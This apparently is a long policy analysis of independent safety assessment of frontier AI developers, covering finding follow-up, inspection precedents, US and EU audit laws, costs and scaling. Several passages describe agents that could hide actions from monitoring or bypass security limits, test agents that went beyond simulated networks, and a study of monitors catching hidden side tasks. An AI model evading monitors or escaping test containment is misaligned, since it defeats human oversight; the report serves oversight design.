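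A part-time director is unlikely to get through a long technical report in the week before a launch. The assessor should add a page that names the decision at stake, the last date on which the committee can affect it, and the evidence that would settle it, and should send that page directly to the committee. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the earlier failures before July.

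### Outsiders who can make inaction expensive

| Who must learn of the finding | What they can do | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Postpone a purchase, restrict the use of a model, switch to another | They depend on the product, or can't tell whether the finding affects their version |
| Insurers | Raise the premium, exclude the loss, make cover conditional on a repair | They can't price a rare disaster, and the developer can go uninsured |
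| Investors | Question managers, pay less for shares, sell | A fault that harms outsiders may not reduce profits |
| The public | Complain, leave, press politicians to act | The finding is technical and the news moves on |
| Courts | Award damages, order a company to stop | Somebody has to suffer harm, sue and obtain the report |
| Legislators and regulators | Demand documents, hold hearings, change the law | Nobody has to send them the finding |

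Governments are influential customers because they can require tests in their purchasing rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese guideline under which ministries buying generative AI complete a check sheet, with verification before release and again after a major model update. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government, but a developer that fixes a model for one large customer will probably fix it for all its customers.

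A private customer may have fewer options. A bank that has built 200 internal tools on one model can't drop it within a week, but it can refuse the next upgrade or keep the model away from payment systems until the developer fixes the fault. To do either, it needs a report that lists the affected versions and uses.

OpenAI's restructuring agreements require directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, so a falling share price shouldn't count for or against fixing a problem. Investors can still influence managers, who decide much of what reaches the directors.

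A written finding can show in court that the developer knew about a fault before it hurt someone. This gives the developer a reason to fix the fault quickly, but also a reason never to invite the assessor, since an assessment could create that evidence.

These six routes tend to fail together. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of producing a repair, the chance that at least one worked would be about 47%. But nearly all of them fail at once if the developer can keep the finding out of the published report.

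### A procedure for following up

The assessor and the developer should agree on how findings will be handled before there are any, when neither knows how much a strict deadline will hurt. The assessor would grade each finding, the developer would respond by a fixed date, someone would retest the fix, and the assessor would publish a list of any findings still unresolved. The deadlines below are examples.

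| Grade | Meaning | Written response | Repair or temporary protection | If it stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm could happen now and nothing else would reliably stop it | 2 working days | 7 days | The board hears at once. The public list includes it after 30 days |
| Major | A protection is much weaker than the developer claims | 10 working days | 60 days | The public list includes it after 90 days |
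| Minor | Records or methods are poor but the protection works | 30 working days | Before the next assessment | The next report includes it |

The assessor has to grade each finding, because if the developer did it, it could downgrade every critical finding to major. If the developer disagrees, the list can show both grades.

In its response, the developer would promise a repair by a specific date, dispute the finding with evidence, or accept the risk in a statement signed by a named executive. Accepting a risk can be reasonable, since some repairs cost more than they are worth or weaken another protection. The signature prevents the company from later claiming that nobody made the decision.

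The retest should include new variants of the original attack, because engineers under time pressure may block the exact sequence of steps in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. Suppose 20% of variants still get through after a repair. If the assessor tries ten independent variants, the chance that all of them fail and the repair looks complete is 11%. With twenty variants, the chance falls to about 1%. The assessor also has to check that the repair is running on every system that needs it.

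The METR–Redwood pilot ended without METR or Redwood verifying the fixes that OpenAI reported. Reuters reports that one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let Codex agents get around security limits and do anything their users were allowed to do. A public list would show both weaknesses as "repair reported, not retested". OpenAI's claim covers only its production safeguards, so a reader can't tell whether weaknesses elsewhere remain open. A contract can allow for a retest by reserving a few days of access after the main work ends.

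An assessor can publish an unresolved finding without helping attackers if the entry gives only the grade, the date, the kind of protection and the status, for example "Major, 3 August, agent monitoring, repair overdue". Disclosure is already harsher in software security, where Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the technical details. Unlike Project Zero, which doesn't need the maker's permission, an assessor needs a contract that gives it the right to publish.

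A public list of unresolved findings puts the first developer to accept one at a disadvantage, because its findings will be visible while a competitor that lets no assessors in seems to have none. Deadlines can also lead to rushed repairs that break something else, so the developer should be able to get an extension if it publishes the reason.

### Three histories of private inspection

Underwriters Laboratories shows how a private mark can become valuable enough that manufacturers change their products to get it. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, set up the laboratory in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who were paying for fires caused by the new electric wiring. The laboratory tested products, listed those that passed and later let manufacturers put its mark on them. Its inspectors also visited factories without warning to check that the goods being made matched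 the samples it had tested.

The laboratory's main sanction was to withhold or withdraw the mark, which was a serious threat because insurers, buyers and local inspectors looked for it. Building codes and US workplace rules later reinforced what insurers had started by requiring many kinds of equipment to have a listing from a recognised laboratory. The mark had advantages that AI assessments lack. Electrical fires were common, so insurers could learn from their own claims whether listed products were safer, and a fuse did not change in the days after it was tested.

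In the second history, buyers had a certificate they could rely on but should not have trusted. In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A Pakistani subcontractor had inspected the factory. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020, but far fewer people would have died if the factory had had working exits.

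No follow-up procedure could have helped, because the certificate contained no finding to follow up. The certificate may even have made things worse, because a foreign buyer with a fresh one had less reason to send someone to check the doors. The workers knew about the exits and had the most to lose, but they had no part in the inspection and no way to make the buyers act.

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and global trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. Its inspectors were private engineers who couldn't close a factory or fine its owner. They published their reports, and each factory received a repair plan with dates, followed by further inspections.

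The inspectors had leverage because the brands had signed a binding contract. Each brand had to help make repairs affordable for factories and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them despite warnings. If a brand broke the contract, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. They did so twice in 2016, and both cases were settled. One of the brands agreed to pay more than $2 million, mostly for repairs.

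A simple example shows why the brands had to act together. Suppose a factory earns $200,000 a year in profit and needs $250,000 in repairs. If one brand with 10% of its orders leaves, the factory loses $20,000 a year, which has a present value of $200,000 at a 10% discount rate. Losing the brand is cheaper than making the repairs. If brands with 60% of the orders must all leave a factory if it isn't repaired, the loss is worth $1.2 million and the owner will make the repairs.

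By 2018 the Accord reported that factories had completed about 85% of the repairs identified in the first inspections, many well behind schedule. There was no comparison group, so some of these repairs might have happened anyway after such a disaster. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a separate scheme led by North American companies, had no union signatories and also reported that most repairs were complete. Like the Accord, it dropped factories that wouldn't comply. The threat of lost orders may therefore have mattered more than arbitration, although arbitration made the brands' threat more believable.

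Large customers of AI developers could sign a similar agreement, promising each other, and perhaps a group representing the public, not to expand their use of a model while a critical finding remained open past its deadline. The assessor would still have no authority over the developer, but leaving a critical finding unresolved would have a consequence agreed in advance.

A clothing brand could choose among thousands of garment factories, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a customer might lose more by leaving a developer than the developer would. A threat to impose a milder penalty is more believable, such as delaying an upgrade or withholding 10% of the fee until the assessor has retested the fix. Competition lawyers would have to review any agreement among rival customers about whom they buy from. Government departments can more easily adopt a common purchasing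 rule, so they may be the best customers to start with.

### Where the law gives a private finding force

A few laws now refer to outside assessors of AI. They differ in whether they require a developer to hire one and in what consequences a bad result can have.

| Law | Role of outside assessment | Possible consequence of a bad finding | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must have a yearly compliance audit | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed 6 July 2026. Audits start in January 2028 |
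| California SB 813 | The state will designate qualified verifiers, but nobody has to hire one | Evidence in a lawsuit over harm | Signed 9 September 2026. Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register and meet independence rules | None directly for the developer. A bad auditor can lose its registration | Signed 9 September 2026. Registry due by January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers must describe their use of outside assessors | Penalties if a developer broke its own framework | Takes effect in January 2027. Registration is open |
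| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act requires testing. The voluntary Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | Investigation and fines | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's law as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The audit requirement applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The first audits are more than a year away, so a developer could legally go through all of 2026 without any outside assessor.

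The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains several terms that an assessor would otherwise have to negotiate. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. A court may have to decide whether that rules out an auditor like Accenture, which shares a business group with Anthropic. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as it safely can.

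The auditor has to describe material deviations and any recommendations for improvement, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to respond to those recommendations. A contract could require a dated response and a retest. The maximum penalty of $3 million is also small, at 0.6% of yearly revenue even for the smallest developer the audit rule covers. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises may worry it more than the fine. Morrison Foerster notes that private citizens can't sue under the law, so the attorney general has to decide whether to act.

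A bigger weakness is that the audit tests compliance with the statute and with a framework the developer writes and can weaken. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has already moved in this direction. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to work with third parties on evaluations and stress tests. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules, provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Violating this weaker framework can lead to penalties under SB 53, an earlier California law.

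California's new laws regulate assessors more than developers. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending them, but explicitly doesn't require any developer to use one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework.

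Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met the identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could use the audit to show that it took care, but the other side could ask what the audit left out and what the developer did with the findings. A record of prompt repairs would therefore be a better defence than the certificate alone.

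The companion law addresses a different problem, misconduct by auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register before offering or conducting covered AI audits from January 2029. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against employees for protected whistleblowing. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. Dishonest assessors therefore have more to lose, but the law doesn't force developers to fix anything.

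New York relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab objects that a company can meet this requirement as well with a consultant who ticks boxes as with a rigorous evaluator. The findings also don't have to reach a regulator. She wants accredited assessors to judge both whether a framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, and she would not let confidentiality agreements keep results from the state.

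New York is building some capacity to respond to such results. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review the frameworks that companies submit. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An assessor whose contract allows it to speak to the state could then report its findings to people competent to handle them.

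In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, but developers can do it themselves. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or an early search finds nobody suitable. Not every developer has signed, and Meta publicly refused to. The Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Those experts would have the Commission's authority behind their requests for access, which no private assessor in the 2026 pilots had.

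### Twenty jurisdictions that mostly rely on self-assessment

Most governments offer private findings less support than these. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil. They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions count toward both figures because the instrument offers a choice.

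Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The other 130 are guidance, strategies and bills that haven't passed. The count gives a sentence in a strategy document the same weight as an enforceable EU article, so it is a better measure of what governments tend to write down than of how much pressure developers feel. It also leaves out the United States, including the Illinois audit.

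When governments do call for independent assessment, they have often borrowed the practice from other fields. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the central bank's guidance asks licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. An assessor may therefore get further by taking a finding to a banking or data protection supervisor than by waiting for an AI regulator. The supervisor usually has power only over the companies using the model, but those companies are the developer's customers.

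Schwab and colleagues also found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the developer, or whoever else did the assessment, to share the result with a named authority. Among the jurisdictions with a public evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds.

### Does voluntary assessment delay regulation?

Critics of voluntary assessment can argue that it gives legislators an excuse to wait. A government may feel less pressure to pass a law if it can point to embedded assessors and a signed White House Accord, and the companies would then keep choosing their own assessors for several more years.

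The survey offers some support for this worry. Twenty-three of the evaluation provisions set up institutes, test facilities or toolkits without requiring any evaluation, a pattern Schwab and colleagues call "capacity first, obligation deferred". A Canadian expert told them that Canada was adding evaluation capacity but that a general AI law was unlikely to follow. The survey can't show that the capacity caused the delay, though, and a government with no wish to regulate might have built nothing.

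A legal duty to hire a competent assessor achieves little if no competent assessors exist. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but people can gain that expertise almost nowhere except by working for developers or on voluntary assessments. The EU Code lets a signatory go without a qualified evaluator if it searches and finds none, and each capable new assessor makes that exception harder to use.

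How long to wait before imposing a duty depends on how quickly assessors improve. Suppose one serious fault arises each year for ten years. If the duty started now and assessors found 30% of faults, they would catch three. If two years of voluntary work raised the detection rate to 60% and the duty started then, they would catch 4.8 of the remaining eight. At that higher rate, they would catch three after a five-year wait, the same as starting now, and only 2.4 after a six-year wait. This comparison overstates the benefit of waiting, because assessors would also learn from compulsory work.

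A legislature can avoid much of the trade-off by passing the duty early but delaying when it takes effect. Illinois left about eighteen months between the governor's signature and the first audits, which gives assessors time to train and developers time to find one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that the law may mark a move from disclosure towards third-party verification. MLex (2026) similarly describes California's laws as a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements, though the critics will have been right about California if those requirements never arrive.

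The reply is therefore stronger than the objection where the law already sets a date for compulsory assessment, and weaker where only voluntary work is planned. Assessors can influence which of these happens by publishing what they couldn't examine and which findings the developer left unresolved. A legislator can use Apollo's complaint about its narrowed pilot to decide what access a statute should guarantee. A favourable summary that mentions no such problems would be more useful to a company arguing that no statute is needed.

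## What it costs to start

Illinois will require audits of its largest developers from January 2028, but building a competent auditor takes time and money. An auditor needs trained staff, tests, secure computers and lawyers before it can deliver its first report, and until then it usually earns nothing from assessments.

### What the assessor has to pay for

Staff are probably the largest cost. METR spent about $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR itself paid none of the employees listed there more than about $244,000. Few people have both the technical and governance skills for this work, and AI developers often lure them away with lucrative offers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Business Standard's *What is METR,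 the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

A good test can be expensive before anyone runs it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. He says that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, and each would lose its value for the test once somebody published it.

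Tests also become too easy as models improve, so the assessor has to keep building harder ones. Reusing old material can save some money. For a study of monitoring, METR gave agents tasks from its existing collection along with new side tasks, then measured how often a second model detected that an agent was pursuing both.

The assessor also has to protect what developers show it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes controls such as phishing-resistant logins, preapproved devices and a log of near misses. METR also paid for an independent examination of its security, recorded in its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). A Type 1 examination covers the design of the controls on a particular date, not how well they work over the following year.

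The theft of METR's API key in March 2026 shows why that difference matters. METR (2026) explains that a researcher had put the key on a personal server outside METR's systems, where a software fault switched off the login. The thieves used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many strange errors, and because a developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill.

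For comparison, Epoch AI lists a grant of the same size, $600,000, for its compute budget in July 2026. After the theft and a separate attack in May, METR hired a security lead, bought more help from outside consultants and moved its public applications to isolated systems. It also lost working time because it shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated the May attack.

Legal work and insurance are smaller costs, but they can delay the start. A lawyer has to negotiate publication rights and liability, and an insurer will want to know the most it might have to pay after a leak or a mistaken report. The liability cap in the contract helps determine that amount, so the assessor should negotiate the contract and the policy together.

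### Keeping a test inside its bounds

Assessors of dangerous capabilities also have to pay for containment, meaning the barriers and monitoring that stop a model from acting outside the test. Two incidents at outside testers, which OpenAI disclosed in August, drew attention to this cost. The UK AI Security Institute had given agents internet access during a hacking test to imitate a real attacker's conditions. The instructions didn't explain how the agents could use that access, and some of them went beyond the simulated networks. At Irregular, a private testing company, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet.

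The institute's test began on a Saturday. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers the following Tuesday, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. An assessor that plans to leave agents running over a weekend should ask who will watch them.

Having one person supervise tests at all hours costs about $1.26 million a year. A week has 168 hours, so the job takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, at $300,000 a year per person including benefits. An assessor could run tests only while staff are at work, but a test that needs a full week of running time would then take more than four weeks, and developers often allow less than four. Automatic limits that stop a test when unexpected traffic appears are a cheaper compromise, although somebody has to build them and check that they work.

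An agent without internet access may fail at tasks it could do with ordinary tools, so complete isolation isn't always the best choice. The assessor can instead build a private copy of the websites and software the agent needs, which costs more but keeps the test fairly realistic. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter barriers and better monitoring help but don't solve the underlying problem of containing a system much smarter than the people guarding it. Containment will therefore probably get more expensive as models improve.

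### What the developer has to pay for

Someone at the developer has to find the right records, remove customer data and explain what the labels mean. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's assessors can also get technical documents and talk with its engineers. A laptop set up to open the files safely costs little compared with this staff time. The hardest time to spare is that of the few engineers who know how a monitor or a training run works, since they usually have other urgent work.

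A developer can save on engineering by giving all its testers one shared connection to the model, with a usage limit. Axios reports that researchers often get this kind of access and quickly reach the limit. Suppose the connection handles 1 million tokens a minute and five testers share it equally. An assessor who wants 500 attempts of 100 million tokens each would need about 174 days. A developer that allows only two weeks of testing would make that assessment impossible without refusing any request.

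Better engineering could also have limited METR's loss. At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on keys like the stolen one. It has since added spending alerts where possible.

The most elaborate access so far may be AVERI's pilot with Google in August 2026. AVERI tested Gemini on questions Google never saw, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. They did this with agreed code redactions and hardware attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically what software it is running (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. Google still controlled part of the system that AVERI had to trust. The public therefore got little assurance about Gemini, but other assessors could reuse the method.

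### A model of the total cost

The total cost, to the assessor and the developers together, is

C = S + D × d + A × a.

S is the assessor's one-off set-up cost. D is the number of developers, and d is the cost of starting with each one. A is the number of assessments, and a is the cost of each one. The prices below are illustrative.

| Part | What it buys | Price |
|---|---|---|
| S | Six specialists for nine months before the first assessment, at $300,000 a year each | $1,350,000 |
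| S | Tests and methods | $700,000 |
| S | Secure computing and an outside security check | $450,000 |
| S | Containment and monitoring | $300,000 |
| S | Legal work and the first year's insurance | $200,000 |
| d | Contract, secured devices, index of records and engineering for access | $400,000 |
| a | Six specialists for eight weeks ($280,000), computing ($120,000) and the developer's staff time ($100,000) | $500,000 |

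S is therefore $3 million, and the first assessment costs $3 million + $400,000 + $500,000 = $3.9 million. If the assessor returns to the same developer, the next one adds only $500,000. At a new developer it adds $900,000. The average falls as the assessor does more work:

| Assessments so far | Average cost, all at one developer | Average cost, a new developer each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,900,000 | $3,900,000 |
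| 5 | $1,180,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 20 | $670,000 | $1,050,000 |

The average cost of an assessment can't fall below $500,000 if the assessor always works with the same developer, or $900,000 if each developer is new, however many assessments it does. Suppose a funder pays $1 million per assessment to cover both sides' costs. With one developer, each payment leaves $500,000 towards the $3.4 million spent on starting, so the project breaks even at the seventh assessment. With a new developer each time, each payment leaves only $100,000 towards S, so the project breaks even at the 30th.

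The model understates the assessor's costs because it leaves out idle time. Three eight-week assessments fill 24 weeks of the year. The assessor still has to pay its six specialists for the other 28, which costs about $970,000, or more than $320,000 per assessment. They can spend those weeks on research or on building tests, but someone has to fund that work.

The startup cost, S, isn't entirely a one-off. If half of the $700,000 collection of tests becomes too easy each year, replacing that half costs $350,000 annually. A new assessor that raises only enough money for its first assessment may find its tests out of date before it gets a second.

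### Reported budgets

AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a goal of $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Kahn. The full goal works out at about $464,000 per staff member per year for all spending, so the example's $300,000 for pay and benefits is not obviously too high. But AVERI mainly does research and policy work. Brundage told Kahn that it was not interested in doing audits itself, and the later test of Gemini was a trial of a method.

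METR has grown much faster. METR's *Updates* also reports that donors committed roughly $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in METR's tax filing for all of 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR, from about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. The $17 million is more than all the contributions METR recorded for 2024, so at least some of it must belong to other years.

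The money also pays for work other than assessments. The nonprofit METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. Dividing METR's budget by the number of its published reviews would overstate the cost of a review, because the budget also covers years of basic research.

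Vals AI, which sells its work, grew from eight staff to about 30 during 2026, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Its $40 million funding round is a budget for growth and doesn't show what developers pay for its services. None of these organisations has reported what a single assessment costs, so it is hard for a newcomer to know what to charge.

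### A much smaller assessment

Some assessments need less than six specialists and an isolated network. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for assessing ordinary AI systems, made up of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a rubric for grading each stage of the work and a report template. The materials are public, so a new assessor could start with them instead of paying to design its own. One of the four overall grades is that the assessor had too little access to judge, which is useful for an assessor that can't compel cooperation.

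Kim and colleagues tried the assessment on two systems. One labelled business documents at a private firm, where they interviewed four people. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. Each interview took one to two hours, so the interviews took 11 to 22 hours in total. If two researchers attended every interview, that would be at most 44 hours of their time, plus preparation, analysis and writing. The researchers give no cost figures.

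Even these short pilots revealed real problems. The document tool began because management was eager to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. The firm had abandoned it by the time of the interviews. A user of the housing tool said there was no way to get concrete information about its effects on the people it was meant to help.

But the researchers relied on what people told them, and skipped the full method's examination of data, code, models and test results. One of the six experts who reviewed the framework thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. The pilots are therefore good evidence that a few days of interviews can find organisational faults, but they provide very little evidence about the cost of checking a frontier developer's claims about its models.

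The experts suggested saving time by replacing some interviews with emails and by asking people fewer questions about stages of the work they don't know well. Kim and colleagues also suggest starting while the organisation is still deciding whether to build the system, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people involved haven't yet left. However, low costs may not be enough to persuade organisations to take part. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business better.

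### The first client

A new assessor has no track record, so developers and readers have little reason to trust it, and it can't build one until a developer gives it access. In the earlier example, a pass from an assessor known to find 80% of faults lowered a 10% risk to 2.2%. If readers think a newcomer is equally likely to find 80% or 30%, a pass lowers their estimate of the risk only to about 4.8%, even if the newcomer actually finds 80%.

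A new assessor can prove part of its ability without a client. Another organisation could plant ten faults in a model whose weights are public and let the newcomer look for them. Finding eight is about 209 times as likely for an assessor with an 80% detection rate as for one with a 30% rate. Readers who started at even odds between the two should now be more than 99% confident that the newcomer is the 80% kind. This assumes that the faults are independent and resemble the ones that matter. The test also measures only skill, because nobody's contract depends on the answer, so readers still won't know whether the assessor would report an unwelcome finding about a company that could refuse to invite it back.

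A new assessor desperate for its first client may also accept a contract that lets the developer block the report. If the developer blocks it, the assessor has spent its money and has nothing to show the next client. The assessor could accept a small scope or even work for free, but it should insist on the right to publish what it examined and how.

### Pilots, grants, shared tools and staff on loan

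| Way to start | What it provides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A first client, and a record if the results are public | The developer can keep the scope narrow |
| Grant | Salaries and equipment before any income | It doesn't create a client |
| Shared tools | Cheaper tests and methods | Everyone may miss the same faults |
| Staff on loan | Experienced people within weeks | They leave, and their employer has its own interests |

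METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. It had already worked with GPT-4 and Claude by then, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that these were informal pilots and that nobody should consider the models audited. This was sensible, because advertising a pilot as a full audit may win an assessor a second client, but it would also make the assessor answerable for faults it never had a chance to find.

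A grant is the best way to cover S, because the assessor has to spend that money before it has anything to sell. In the example, a $3 million grant would reduce the cost left to cover on the first assessment from $3.9 million to $900,000. The donor could hold back the last part until the assessor signs a contract with a developer, to avoid funding an organisation that never moves beyond preparation. This condition would give the developer a little more bargaining power, so the deadline for signing should be generous.

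Shared tools reduce S for every newcomer that uses them. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale promised jointly developed tests that developers of any size could take once, sharing the results with other governments' institutes if they wished. Scale gained both a method and a public body's endorsement, which is valuable to an assessor looking for clients. The endorsement couldn't guarantee Scale's independence, and a few months later Meta, itself a developer, bought a 49% stake in the company.

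Borrowing staff may be the quickest way to fill the gaps in a new team. Brundage told Kahn that he imagines "dream teams" that combine people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. The lender pays its staff unless the assessor reimburses it, so a loan mostly shifts the cost from the assessor to the lender. It saves money overall if the borrowed staff arrive already trained and can return to useful work afterwards. The assessor has to check what the lender sells to the developer, and it needs at least one permanent employee who understands the borrowed staff's methods after they leave.

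A team can combine these options to save more. If three of the six specialists in the example are already trained and join on loan only for the assessment, the team saves $675,000 in salaries during the nine months of preparation. If shared tests save another $400,000, the first assessment costs about $2.8 million instead of $3.9 million, before any grant.

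## Assessing many developers

An assessor that has built a good test can run it at ten developers for little more than it costs to run it at one, and can reuse its scoring code, report template and draft contract. But at each developer, somebody still has to read the logs, interview staff and negotiate over redactions, which takes about as long at the tenth as at the first.

### Staff and secrets

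Suppose one assessor examines ten developers three times a year each, and every assessment takes six people four months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI did. That is 24 person-months per assessment and 720 a year, the full-time work of 60 people. If holidays, training and repairs to old tests leave only 70% of their time for assessments, the assessor needs about 86 people. That is well above METR's entire staff, and each assessment would still cover only one family of risks.

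Reusing methods saves only a limited amount of work. If eight of the 24 months go into building tests that can be used for all ten developers, the assessor spends those eight months once and another 16 on each of the 30 assessments. The total is 488 person-months, or about 58 people at 70%. The assessor needs more people if the tests go out of date within the year.

Hiring that many people takes time. If every trained assessor trains one newcomer a year, a field of 20 people passes 86 in its third year. If developers also hire away a quarter of the field each year, it passes 86 in its fourth. Brundage and colleagues want to recruit from universities, where graduate students and postdoctoral researchers already have many of the skills and could use the income. But some of them will later want jobs at the companies they assessed.

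As an assessor takes on more developers, keeping their secrets becomes harder than finding enough staff. Ten clients make 45 pairs of rivals, and the assessor must keep what it learns about each company from reaching the others. The strictest solution is a separate team for each developer. Ten teams of six would use all 60 people in the example, but each team would be busy all year, and nobody from another team could step in when someone fell ill. An assessor with two biologists can't put one on every team, and if both work for all ten developers, they will learn the secrets of all ten. Export controls may limit the choice of staff further, because some information may be closed to foreign nationals.

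Dividing the developers among several assessors protects their secrets better but makes each assessor more dependent on its clients. The table assumes that each developer has one assessor, that all developers pay the same fee and that the assessors have no other income.

| Assessors | Clients of each | Pairs of rivals that share an assessor | Income from one client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 10% |
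| 2 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it pays 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. To stay below 15%, an assessor needs at least seven clients that pay equal fees and are all rivals. Brundage and colleagues concede that there may be too few frontier developers for such a limit. They suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that assessors could also work for other AI companies.

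### Queues

Waiting times can't be worked out from a yearly total of staff, because they also depend on when models arrive. For example, a biology team that needs two weeks per model and gets one model from each of ten developers every six months is busy for 20 weeks out of 26. If the models arrive evenly spaced, no developer waits. If all ten arrive in the same week, the last one waits 18 weeks and the average wait is nine weeks. Developers have reasons to release at similar times, such as responding to a rival's launch.

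Queues form even without such clusters. If models arrive at random and one team tests them all, the average wait is

s × u / [2(1 − u)],

where s is the length of a test and u is the share of time the team is busy. The biology team, at 77%, would keep developers waiting for 3.3 weeks on average. At 90% the wait would be nine weeks. A funder who sees the team idle for a few weeks and gives it more clients may therefore nearly triple the wait.

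An assessor without authority can't make a developer delay a release for nine weeks. Either the developer will release the model untested, or the assessor will shorten the test and miss more faults. The assessor can leave more time for testing new models by scheduling other work, such as regular governance reviews, for quiet months. It can also publish its queue, so readers can see which models were released before their turn to be tested.

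### One assessor, one blind spot

Besides making assessors dependent on large clients, concentration raises the chance that a shared flaw goes undetected at every developer. Suppose ten developers have copied the same flawed monitor from one another, and each assessor's method has a 20% chance of being unable to detect the flaw. If one assessor serves all ten, it has a 20% chance of missing the flaw at every one. If five assessors with unrelated methods serve two developers each, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%.

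In both cases, the flaw goes unnoticed at an average of two developers out of ten. But with five assessors, at least one almost always finds it and can warn the others, if the contracts allow it.

### Shopping for a lenient assessor

The more assessors there are, the more chances a developer has to find a lenient one. After top-rated mortgage products collapsed in 2007 and 2008, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modelled this problem for credit rating agencies in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012).

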